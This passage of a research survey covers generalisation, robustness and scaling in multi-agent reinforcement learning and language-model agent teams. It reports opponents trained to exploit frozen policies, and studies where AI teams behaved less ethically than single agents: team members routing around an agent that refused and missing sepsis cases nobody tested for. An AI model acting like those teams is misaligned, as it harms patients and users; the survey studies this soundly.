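The partners so far have been single agents with the same goal as the agent under test. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo et al., 2021) introduced tests for larger groups whose members may have conflicting interests. Each test scenario combines a "substrate", the physical setting and its rules, with a "background population" of agents that the learners have never encountered. The agents under test, called the "focal population", may train among themselves on the substrate for any length of time, but must then interact with the background population without further training.

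For example, the substrate might be a warehouse with too few charging stations, where the focal robots have learned to take turns. The background robots might take turns only with robots that have done so before, or they might always push in. A focal population that yields to everyone would do well with the first kind of background robot and badly with the second.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents know the substrate because the test is supposed to isolate the social change. It also specifies what is being judged, which is the training process, by way of the population it produces. "Scalable" in the 2021 title describes neither the agents nor their training. It means that researchers can add scenarios with little human labour, because reinforcement learning produces the background populations. The first version had about 85 scenarios and the second has more than 250. (The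 later Concordia contest set similar tests for language-model agents.)

### Opponents trained to exploit a policy

Unlike Melting Pot's background agents, the opponents in *Adversarial Policies* look for weaknesses in the agents they meet. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze a trained policy, the victim, and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent whose only aim was to beat it. In contests between simulated humanoid robots, some of these opponents won by lying on the ground or moving their limbs oddly, which made the victims lose their balance or stop playing sensibly. Later studies used the same approach on Go programs stronger than any human. The attackers won most of their games by steering play into unusual positions that the programs misjudged, although amateurs could beat the attackers. Training the programs against known attacks helped, but new attackers found other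 weaknesses.

This is compatible with Carroll and colleagues' point that an opponent's mistakes only help, because their point holds for a perfect policy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect policy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. A trained policy is only close to perfect, and an attacker can specialise in exploiting its remaining flaws. Suppose a program plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. It breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but against one who always plays paper, it loses 40% of the games and wins 30%. Evaluators who averaged results over ordinary opponents would miss this weakness, however many opponents they tried.

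As with image classifiers, surviving one attack guarantees nothing, because a stronger attacker might succeed.

In a cooperative game, the worst case over all possible partners is useless. In the lever game, a saboteur could always choose a different lever from the agent, so every fixed choice would earn zero. The strict worst case therefore ranks all choices equally, as in Grand-Clément's example. A guarantee is useful only if it assumes some limit on what the partner or the environment may do.

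### Robust Markov games

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several agents, each of which may have its own reward. A robust Markov game adds an uncertainty set of transition probabilities. If agent i considers the set Uᵢ plausible, its score for a joint policy π is

min over T in Uᵢ of Rᵢ(π, T),

where Rᵢ is agent i's expected return. The usual aim is a robust equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its own worst-case score by changing only its own policy. Each agent may have a different worst case in mind. A blocked aisle may ruin one robot's shift and leave another unaffected.

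The shape of the uncertainty set determines how much data the agents need. The obvious choice, following the rectangular sets of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui, is a separate set for every state and joint action. The learner then has to observe what each joint action does in order to centre its set correctly. With ten agents and five actions each, 100 observations of every joint action would mean almost a billion observations per state. Laixi Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) gave an algorithm for such games whose data requirement grows with the number of joint actions.

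Alternatively, each agent can have one set for each of its own actions, centred on what happens on average when it takes that action and the others follow their current policies. Ten agents then need only 50 sets per state, and they can estimate the averages by playing. A follow-up by Laixi Shi and other researchers used sets of this kind to avoid the exponential growth. Their result covers equilibria in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal.

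The two kinds of set can give similar worst-case values. Suppose a robot takes one action, and its neighbours' choices lead to a clear junction worth 10 with probability 0.9 or a queue worth 2 with probability 0.1, for an expected value of 9.2. An adversary may move up to 0.1 of the probability to a blocked aisle worth 0. With a separate set for each joint action, the adversary can reduce the junction's expected value to 9 and the queue's to 1.8, so the worst case is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 8.28. With a single set around the average, the adversary can take all of its 0.1 from the junction, so the worst case is 9.2 − 1 = 8.2. The single set is slightly more pessimistic here. It also changes whenever the neighbours change their policies, so its guarantee applies to a particular combination of policies.

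### Robustness and resilience

These sets concern the environment, but deployed agents may also misread their sensors or fail to carry out an action. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared 13 types of disturbance. They define robustness as performance while a disturbance lasts and resilience as recovery after it has ended. Let u be a disturbance drawn from a set U, and let rₜ be the team's reward at time t. Then

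robustness = average over u of the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ with u acting throughout,

resilience = average over u of the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ from state s_u onwards, with no further disturbance,

where s_u is a state in which u has left the team. If a warehouse floor is wet all day, the day's deliveries measure robustness. If the floor dries at noon and the robots are scattered in the wrong aisles, the afternoon's deliveries measure resilience.

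A team can have one property without the other. Li and colleagues describe policies that recovered from strange starting positions but failed under constant noise because they lacked fine control, and others that tolerated constant noise but could not recover from positions rarely seen in training. They regard resilience as a practical form of generalisation because the policy has to cope with unfamiliar starting states.

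The 18 tasks involved robot hands, groups of drones, traffic signals and voltage control in a power grid. For each task, the experimenters trained 34 versions, changing one setting at a time, and repeated each with five random seeds, which produced 3,060 trained teams. They tested every team once under normal conditions and twice under each of the 13 disturbances, once for robustness and once for resilience. These 27 tests per team made 82,620 experiments in total.

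| What the experimenters disturbed | How | Whom it affected | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, a step-by-step attack or a learned attack | All agents slightly, or one agent more strongly | 6 |
| Actions | Random actions, a step-by-step attack or a learned attack | All agents slightly, or one agent more strongly | 6 |
| Environment | Changed mass, speed and similar properties | The whole team | 1 |

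Teams that did well under normal conditions also tended to be robust and resilient when the disturbances were mild. The link weakened as the disturbances did more damage, and the correlation between the damage and this weakening was strong, at 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. A designer who expects slight sensor noise can therefore concentrate on ordinary performance, but that performance is a poor guide to how the team will cope with a severe attack.

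Robustness to one type of disturbance was also a poor guide to robustness to another. Correlations between observation, action and environment disturbances were significantly lower than those within each type. Correlations between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents were also lower than those within each group, although the statistical evidence was weaker. Li and colleagues call these disturbances "uncorrelated", but a significantly lower correlation can still be above zero. Even so, a team of agents that passes a test with noisy actions still needs a test with noisy sensors.

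The best algorithm also depended on the disturbance. MADDPG, which adds random noise to actions throughout training, handled disturbed actions better, while MAPPO and HAPPO, two multi-agent versions of PPO, handled disturbed observations better. In half of the tasks, the settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The common practice of sharing one set of parameters among all agents often reduced both robustness and resilience. Choosing the best settings for each task improved normal performance by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These gains may be overstated, because the experimenters chose the settings by their combined scores on the same three measures.

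The formulas average over disturbances, but some of the tests do not. For the environment, Li and colleagues drew 50 sets of physical properties and reported the worst result. If returns were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average would be 50, while the worst of 50 draws would be about 2 and the worst of 500 about 0.2. The score therefore depends on the number of draws, and it may still miss the true worst case if a rare failure appears in none of them. The step-by-step and learned attacks are also designed to come close to the worst case, whereas random noise is not. "Robustness" therefore refers to several kinds of score, even within one study that gives it an explicit formula.

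### New partners, new places and both at once

Replacing a partner does not always reduce performance. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, trained teams of two drones and two observers to catch moving targets. Each agent learned separately with PPO. They then replaced one agent at a time with a newcomer trained by a different algorithm. The average reward was 125 with the original team and 129 with the newcomer. Training with a rotating set of teammates raised these averages to 153 and 175 respectively, but took three times as many steps in total.

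LeRoy and Kolb suggest that separate learning protects against private codes, because every agent's partners keep changing as they learn. Lanctot and colleagues, however, found that their independent learners overfit to each other. The task may explain the difference. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones can see it automatically, so the agents have less need for a code. LeRoy and Kolb's evidence is also limited to one environment and one kind of newcomer. The rewards varied so much, with standard deviations of about 140 to 180, that reliably detecting a true difference of 45 points between the two training methods would take more than 200 independent runs of each. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that the methods are equally good.

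Carroll and colleagues had wondered whether an agent trained in many kitchens would be forced to learn more general habits, and so work better with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested this by varying partners and environments separately. In a simple game, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. The experimenters crossed familiar and new partners with familiar and new goal locations:

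| Training | New partner, familiar goals | Familiar partner, new goals | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many partners, one set of goals | Good | Failed | Failed |
| Self-play, many sets of goals | Worse than with a familiar partner | Good | About half the score of the combined method |
| Many partners and many sets of goals | Good | Good | Best |

Agents that had practised with varied partners were still unprepared for new places, and varied places alone did not fully prepare agents for new partners. In Overcooked, the method that combined both kinds of variety also earned the highest scores with 73 human players. It had not trained in either of the two kitchens used in that test, whereas most of the competing methods had. Zhang and colleagues also made the agent predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. They could estimate how well trained an AI partner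 was from the agent's internal signals, and the estimate improved as the game went on. The agent's behaviour changed with the partner's skill even though its parameters stayed fixed.

Other attempts to adapt from experience alone have failed. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested models that read a record of their recent games and are supposed to improve without any change to their parameters. One model, AD, learns to imitate the way a learner improves over time. Another, DPT, learns to predict the best action from the record. A third, AMAGO, trains directly for high reward. All of them learned from recorded games with 80 partners that reinforcement learning had produced, and then played a harder version of Overcooked with hand-written partners. These are the average returns:

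| Test | AD | DPT | AMAGO | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The models did about as well as random actions in familiar kitchens and worse than random in new ones. Their scores did not rise over 100 games with the same partner, and longer records and larger models helped little, if at all. In one new kitchen, the most capable type of partner scored 17.9 with an agent that acted at random, but 3.3 with AD and 2.3 with DPT.

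However, the flat scores are weaker evidence than they seem. In four of the six familiar kitchens, AD and DPT both scored 0 with the two least capable types of partner and 40 with the most capable type. The result depended almost entirely on the partner, so adapting could have made little difference to the score. The test in new kitchens also changes the partner and the kitchen together. Jing and colleagues call this "layout generalization", but they did not test familiar partners in new kitchens, so the drop could come from the new kitchen alone or from its combination with a new partner.

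Zhang and colleagues' agent succeeded at a similar task, also with fixed parameters. It had practised with live partners in many different generated kitchens, whereas Jing and colleagues' models learned from recordings in a few. Variety may matter more than the use of recordings. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) also trained teams from recordings. Adding kinds of task, including tasks with different numbers of agents, improved performance on new tasks far more than adding recordings of the same tasks. The test partners differed too, as most of Zhang and colleagues' artificial ones came from the same training method as the agent itself, while Jing and colleagues deliberately chose partners unlike any in training.

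## Language models since 2020: more computation, and more agents

The agents in the Overcooked experiments practised in a limited set of kitchens and with a limited set of partners, whereas a large language model trains on text from much of the public internet. It learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In research on these models, "scalability" at first meant that more computation in training brought a predictable improvement. Once developers began to combine models into teams, it again meant coping with a growing number of agents.

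### A predictable fall in loss

Researchers score next-token prediction by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better models have a lower loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of about 1.95.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation. If only the number of parameters P limits the model, then

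loss ≈ (P₀/P)^0.076,

where P₀ is a constant. Doubling P lowers the loss by about 5% from any starting size, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The returns are poor but regular, so a developer can measure the curve on cheap models and extrapolate it to an expensive one. Amdahl's law concerned how fast a machine finishes a job, whereas this one concerns how good the result is.

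Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra computation on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) came to a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training more than 400 models. For P parameters and D training tokens, they fitted

loss = E + A/P^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. Training takes roughly 6PD arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets less data. With ten times the budget, Kaplan and colleagues' results favoured a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about the same factor, which is 3.2.

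They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Their formula gives these values:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better on most tasks and beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

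The formula does not predict those seven points, because nothing in it converts loss into exam marks. A fall in loss from 1.99 to 1.94 means that the typical probability of the right token (its geometric mean) rises from about 13.6% to 14.4%. The loss is also an average over all tokens in text of the same kind as the training data, so a model could improve on average while remaining very bad at something rare. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on other kinds of text fell along with the loss on the training mix, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. This resembles the line that Miller and colleagues later found for image classifiers. The Kaplan result is evidence about predicting other text, but it guarantees nothing about truthfulness or about what a model will do when given tools.

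Later work changed the formula's constants more than its general shape. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data recovered from Hoffmann and colleagues' plots. They estimated β at 0.37 instead of 0.28, but their fit still supported increasing parameters and data together. Developers have also deliberately departed from that advice. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model of 2024, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Training a small model for this long makes sense because it is cheaper to run afterwards than a larger one.

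In 2026, scaling laws are used mainly to plan the first stage of training. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, credit them with giving the field "a shared unit" for deciding when and how to enlarge a model. The original formulas do not cover later training by trial and error or the computation a model uses while answering, both of which now strongly affect performance.

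### Transfer measured in saved data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, applied the same approach to transfer. They first trained models on English text (pre-training) and then trained them further on Python code (fine-tuning). For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes on Python alone. Their measure, the effective data transferred, is the extra Python that a model starting from nothing would need in order to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, this amount was roughly

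D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × P^0.38,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning. For a model with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python, pre-training is worth another 250 million characters. With ten million characters of Python it is worth 380 million. Pre-training therefore multiplies the available data by about 250 in the first case and 39 in the second.

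This measure is close to Taylor and Stone's time to threshold, but it counts data instead of time. Neither measure includes the earlier training. Hernandez and colleagues also saw negative transfer. When there was plenty of Python to train on, a small pre-trained model could perform worse than one trained from scratch, an effect they called "ossification".

### When a team beats a single agent

A language-model agent works in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reading the results before deciding what to do next. Developers can form a team by giving several models different instructions and letting them exchange messages. Generating these messages takes computation, but developers do not have to train the team on its joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents.

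Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without checking them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they reach a consensus.
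- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct messages between the other agents.

They tested nine models on four benchmarks and eight of those models on two more, which made 260 configurations. Teams and single agents had the same total budget, on average 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. These are approximate success rates in percent, averaged over the models:

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
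|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |

Financial analysis divides well among agents, since one can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting in Minecraft divides poorly, and a single agent did it in three turns by looking up a recipe, moving the materials and making the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third had necessary work. Over all the tasks and kinds of team, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

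Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds in about 45% of attempts, because there is less left to gain and coordination still uses tokens. This rule matched 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the two later benchmarks. Some average results do not fit it. Decentralised teams raised success in office work from 63% to 66%, and centralised teams did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, even though single agents succeeded only 34% of the time.

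The statistical support is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. In the regression, the rule corresponds to an interaction between single-agent success and team size, which is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. Single-agent success still has a significant effect, but the effect is positive, so it mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. With only six benchmarks, 45% is best treated as a rule of thumb.

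The regression correctly predicts the best architecture for 87% of configurations left out of the fit, although it explains only 37% of the variation in success. A version that uses only model capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. Predicting success rates on a new benchmark was even harder, so this scaling law generalises better to new configurations than to new tasks.

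The study also reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. This is an estimate of the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not a ratio of error rates. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents.

The number of reasoning turns grew faster than the team. For n agents, Kim and colleagues fitted

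turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

For ten agents this gives 157 turns, compared with a measured 7.2 for single agents. If both have 4,800 tokens, the single agent can spend about 670 per turn and the team about 31, which is a sentence or two. The paper argues on this basis that teams of more than three or four agents have too few tokens per turn to reason well. But the ten-agent figure is an extrapolation, and the limit of three or four agents depends on the fixed token budget. In a separate test with up to nine agents, one of the weaker models did best in a team of seven.

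### How many independent answers a team gives

Even with unlimited tokens, an extra agent adds little if it repeats what the others have said. Bertalanič and Fortuna named their law after Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that people working together each exert less force than they do alone. They borrow a formula from survey statistics. If the answers of N agents have a correlation of ρ with each other, they contain as much information as

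N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Ten agents are worth ten if ρ is 0, 1.8 if it is 0.5, and one if it is 1. The correlation may change as the team grows, so they model it as ρ = c/N^β, which gives

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)/N^β).

The exponent β determines how N_eff grows in very large teams. If β is 0, N_eff can never exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, N_eff keeps growing, but more and more slowly. It grows in proportion to the team only if β is at least 1.

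One of their experiments used up to 30 copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on arithmetic word problems. Every agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition it saw the other agents' answers before revising, and in the self-correction condition it saw only its own. The fitted constants were c = 0.57 and β = 0.014 for debate, and c = 0.34 and β = 0.252 for self-correction. A debating team made up of three different models had c = 0.35 and β of about 0. The law then gives these effective team sizes:

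| Agents | Debate, one model | Debate, three models | Self-correction, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.8 |

Thirty debaters gave less varied answers than five agents that never communicated. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 debaters were equivalent to only about 1.2 independent agents.

More varied answers are not necessarily more accurate, though. On the arithmetic problems, a vote among the agents' first answers was right about 10% of the time, and revision raised this to between 26% and 28% under both conditions. The self-correcting agents had no contact with each other, so most of the gain seems to come from a second look at the problem. By Bertalanič and Fortuna's own constants, mixing models raises a team's ceiling from about 1.8 to 2.9. Because β is still about 0, this does not support their claim that mixing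 models lets a team escape the ceiling.

The law is useful mainly because it lets a small pilot replace a large experiment. Constants fitted to teams of two, three and five predicted efficiency in teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5% to 12%, depending on the model family. The main experiments gave every agent the same question, so their results do not apply directly to teams that divide up the work, such as the financial analysts in Kim and colleagues' study.

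### From eight agents to a thousand

Other studies from 2026 also found an optimum below ten agents, by different measures. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions in turn. Small models did worse in teams than alone. With larger models, accuracy usually rose and then fell as agents were added. Because the length of a discussion might itself confuse a model, they also padded all discussions to the same length. With this padding, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% in abstract algebra with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. But each subject had only 17 questions, asked three times, so the drop from four agents to eight was four answers out of 51.

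Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, gave web-development tasks to teams of up to 32 agents. They found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, but total token use kept rising with team size. Token use does not measure the quality of the software the teams wrote.

A larger group of agents can also complete more tasks while becoming less efficient. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) reports that when a group doubled from 10 agents to 20, most models completed more tasks in total. Yet one measure of efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. Whether these groups count as scalable may therefore depend on whether the term refers to total output or to the cost of each task.

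Much larger teams have succeeded at software and mathematics. In *Agensh* (2026), teams had six hours to reproduce complex programs and scored by the share of tests that their version passed:

| Agents | Average of five programs (%) | Pandoc, a document converter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3 | 33.9 |
| 8 | 20.7 | – |
| 32 | 26.5 | – |
| 128 | 28.8 | 50.9 |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1 |

Increasing the team from one agent to eight added less than 1.5 points, so researchers who stopped at eight could easily have concluded that team size hardly mattered. Going from 128 agents to 1,024 added about four points on the one program tested.

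*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents had needed 11 days, a specialised platform and a researcher's guidance. The larger team used a third as many tokens. It also had a newer model and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had already proved, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of team size.

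These results are compatible with a limit of three or four agents because the experimenters held different things fixed. Kim and colleagues fixed the total number of tokens, so each new agent left fewer for the others. *Agensh* fixed the time, so 128 agents could do many times as much work in six hours as one agent could. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem used about two billion output tokens, or two million each. Amdahl and Gustafson had reached opposite conclusions about parallel computers for a similar reason.

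The tasks also differ in how easily mistakes can be caught. Programs can be tested, and Lean, the language of the Fermat proof, checks every step, so one agent's mistake need not spread to the others. Where agents have no such checks, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) suggests varying the agents before adding more. When the total number of model calls was fixed, adding identical agents brought diminishing returns, and teams with varied models and roles consistently did better.

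### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar subjects

In the Fermat team, every agent had a place in a hierarchy and worked towards the same goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with defined inputs and outputs. They have trouble when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody is clearly in charge.

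In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) tested agents in situations of the second kind. Their 2024 contest adapted the Melting Pot tests to agents that interact in ordinary language. It had five settings, including haggling, a labour dispute and the choice of a pub. Contestants wrote the code around a language model, such as its memory and prompts, but did not supply the model, so nobody could win by paying for a better one.

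Each scenario added background agents with a fixed style, such as naive altruists or agents that cooperate only with those who cooperate. In "resident" mode, copies of the contestant's agent formed the majority, which tested whether they could keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. In "visitor" mode, they were the minority and had to learn the majority's conventions. Contestants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers scored them on held-out ones. Some agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. These results are for 2024 models, and newer ones may well do better.

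A team may also fail on a new subject even though the model behind it knows that subject. So, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, studied methods that use a few dozen examples to choose the agents' roles and decide who sends messages to whom. The underlying model does not change. They tuned teams on one subject and tested them on six. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, for a method called AgentDropout:

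| Tuned on | Law | Detective puzzles | Science | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 63.5 | 44.2 | 41.8 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Science | 61.8 | 34.2 | 38.9 | 62.8 | 47.5 |
| Common sense | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 15.7 | 72.5 |
| All six subjects | 60.2 | 46.7 | 41.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |

The team tuned on law did better at science than the team tuned on science. The team tuned on common sense did very badly in almost every other subject, because its tuning questions were all true-or-false and it kept answering "True" to multiple-choice questions. Tuning on a mix of subjects, with no more examples in total, largely prevented this.

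So and colleagues argue that even the successes can be misleading. In one case, an agent assigned to extract legal text tried to solve a physics problem, and later agents ignored or repeated earlier work, but the final answer was still right. They call this "illusory coordination", because the individual model was strong enough to make up for a team that was not working as designed. To detect it, they give each agent's output a score that rises the more it resembles the agent's role description and the less it resembles the other agents' outputs. When the team designed for law was given science problems, this score fell to 22% of its value for law.

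That drop is hard to interpret, because a correct answer about physics will look different from a job description about law. The score also varied widely within a team's own subject. A stronger test replaced parts of the team and showed that the agents' roles clearly mattered, but who sent messages to whom often made little difference. Giving agents the roles of a team tuned on another subject cut accuracy by 9 to 19 points, while replacing the connections between agents changed it by −5 to +3 points.

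### Safe alone, less safe in a team

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and avoid causing harm, and mostly test this with one model at a time. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Each task set a business goal against an ethical one. On average, teams did better on business and worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, single agents running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than teams did, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap came from refusals, which received perfect ethics scores. In a team, the other agents stopped writing to an agent that refused and carried on without it. When all refusals were excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points.

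Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so even a perfect program could catch at most half the cases without exceeding it. The agents therefore had to decide whether to miss the detection target or go over budget.

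The standard team consisted of a project manager and eight programmers. The table shows how far the share of sepsis cases caught, and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in a second task, fell below the single agent's result, in percentage points:

| Model | Sepsis | News recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
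| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from tests of the model alone, or from how the same team behaved on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, an effect psychologists first studied in bystanders at emergencies. Each programmer tested part of the program, and often no agent ran the whole program on real patient records. An agent that noticed missed cases might treat them as another agent's job. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Adjusting for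 these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

That calculation does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and the model reading the transcripts had been told how each run ended, which may have biased its judgement. The experiments with different kinds of team are better evidence. Group chats, mutual review and telling every programmer that they were responsible did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. Teams recovered when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and the manager also wrote down the safety requirements. In the sepsis task, this combination brought teams level with single agents for every model. In the news task, it did so for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

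The study shows that a team can be less safe than one of its members, but all five models came from Anthropic. Most of the software teams had nine agents, so the study does not show whether a team of 100 would be less safe than a team of nine.

### What still counts as unseen

Cobbe and colleagues could list the 500 CoinRun levels on which an agent had trained, so they knew that every other level was new to it. No outside evaluator can make such a list for a model trained on much of the internet. Smith and colleagues' scenarios were new to the contestants, but the model's training data presumably included many accounts of haggling and strikes. Physics was new to the roles that So and colleagues had tuned on legal questions, but the training data of the model filling those roles surely included it.

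Evaluators cannot calculate the generalisation gap for the underlying model, because they would need a known set of training cases. Ben-David and colleagues' bound has a similar limitation, because it needs a sample of the source data to measure the distance to the target. Evaluators can still calculate the generalisation gap for anything that developers add later from known data, such as the roles in a team. They can also write or generate test cases after training. This rules out memorisation of those exact cases, though a new problem may be a close copy of an old one.

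Evaluators can measure robustness without knowing the training data, because they choose the disturbances themselves. Replacing a single agent with a team can be one such disturbance. Srinivasan and colleagues reported both the average and the 10th percentile of runs. The 10th percentile is a compromise between average and worst-case scoring, and with about 30 runs per configuration, it depends on roughly the three worst runs.

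Measuring transfer still requires a baseline, but a model without pre-training is rarely a useful one because it cannot follow instructions. Hernandez and colleagues could use such a baseline because their models were small and predicting Python requires no instructions. Evaluators of a large model can instead compare it with the same model before fine-tuning, or compare a team of agents with a single agent. These comparisons measure what the fine-tuning or the team added, but not what the model learned in pre-training. Evaluators can measure scalability without this problem, because they compare a system with itself at different sizes.

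Tests with new partners need a stricter rule for language models than they did for small agents. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, but copies of one language model come from the same run, whatever their roles. On Bertalanič and Fortuna's multiple-choice questions, such copies had a correlation of about 0.97 before exchanging any messages. A team of copies is therefore closer to self-play, and its success is weak evidence that any member could work with a model from another developer.

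## Proposals for a common vocabulary, 2019 to 2026

An evaluator who calls a team of language models "robust" still has to choose among several meanings of the word, including those used in control engineering and statistics. Since 2019, researchers, lawmakers and standards bodies have proposed definitions meant to work across whole fields, but they disagree about whether robustness or generalisation is the broader concept. The AI researcher François Chollet treats robustness as a narrow form of generalisation, Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote treat it as a separate and wider concept, and an international standard includes generalisation under robustness.

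### Chollet's grades of generalisation

Chollet's proposal of 2019 began with a complaint about benchmarks. Developers usually measured skill at one task, such as a board game. But they can buy almost any level of skill with built-in knowledge or more training data, and the resulting score reveals little about how the system would handle anything else. Chollet therefore graded systems by how much novelty they can cope with:

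- A system with no generalisation faces no novelty at all. An example is a program that works through every possible game of noughts and crosses.
- Local generalisation, which Chollet also calls robustness, is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution in a known task, after plenty of examples. An image classifier that can label new pictures of cats and dogs has this ability.
- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a wide category of tasks, including situations that the system's creators did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it.
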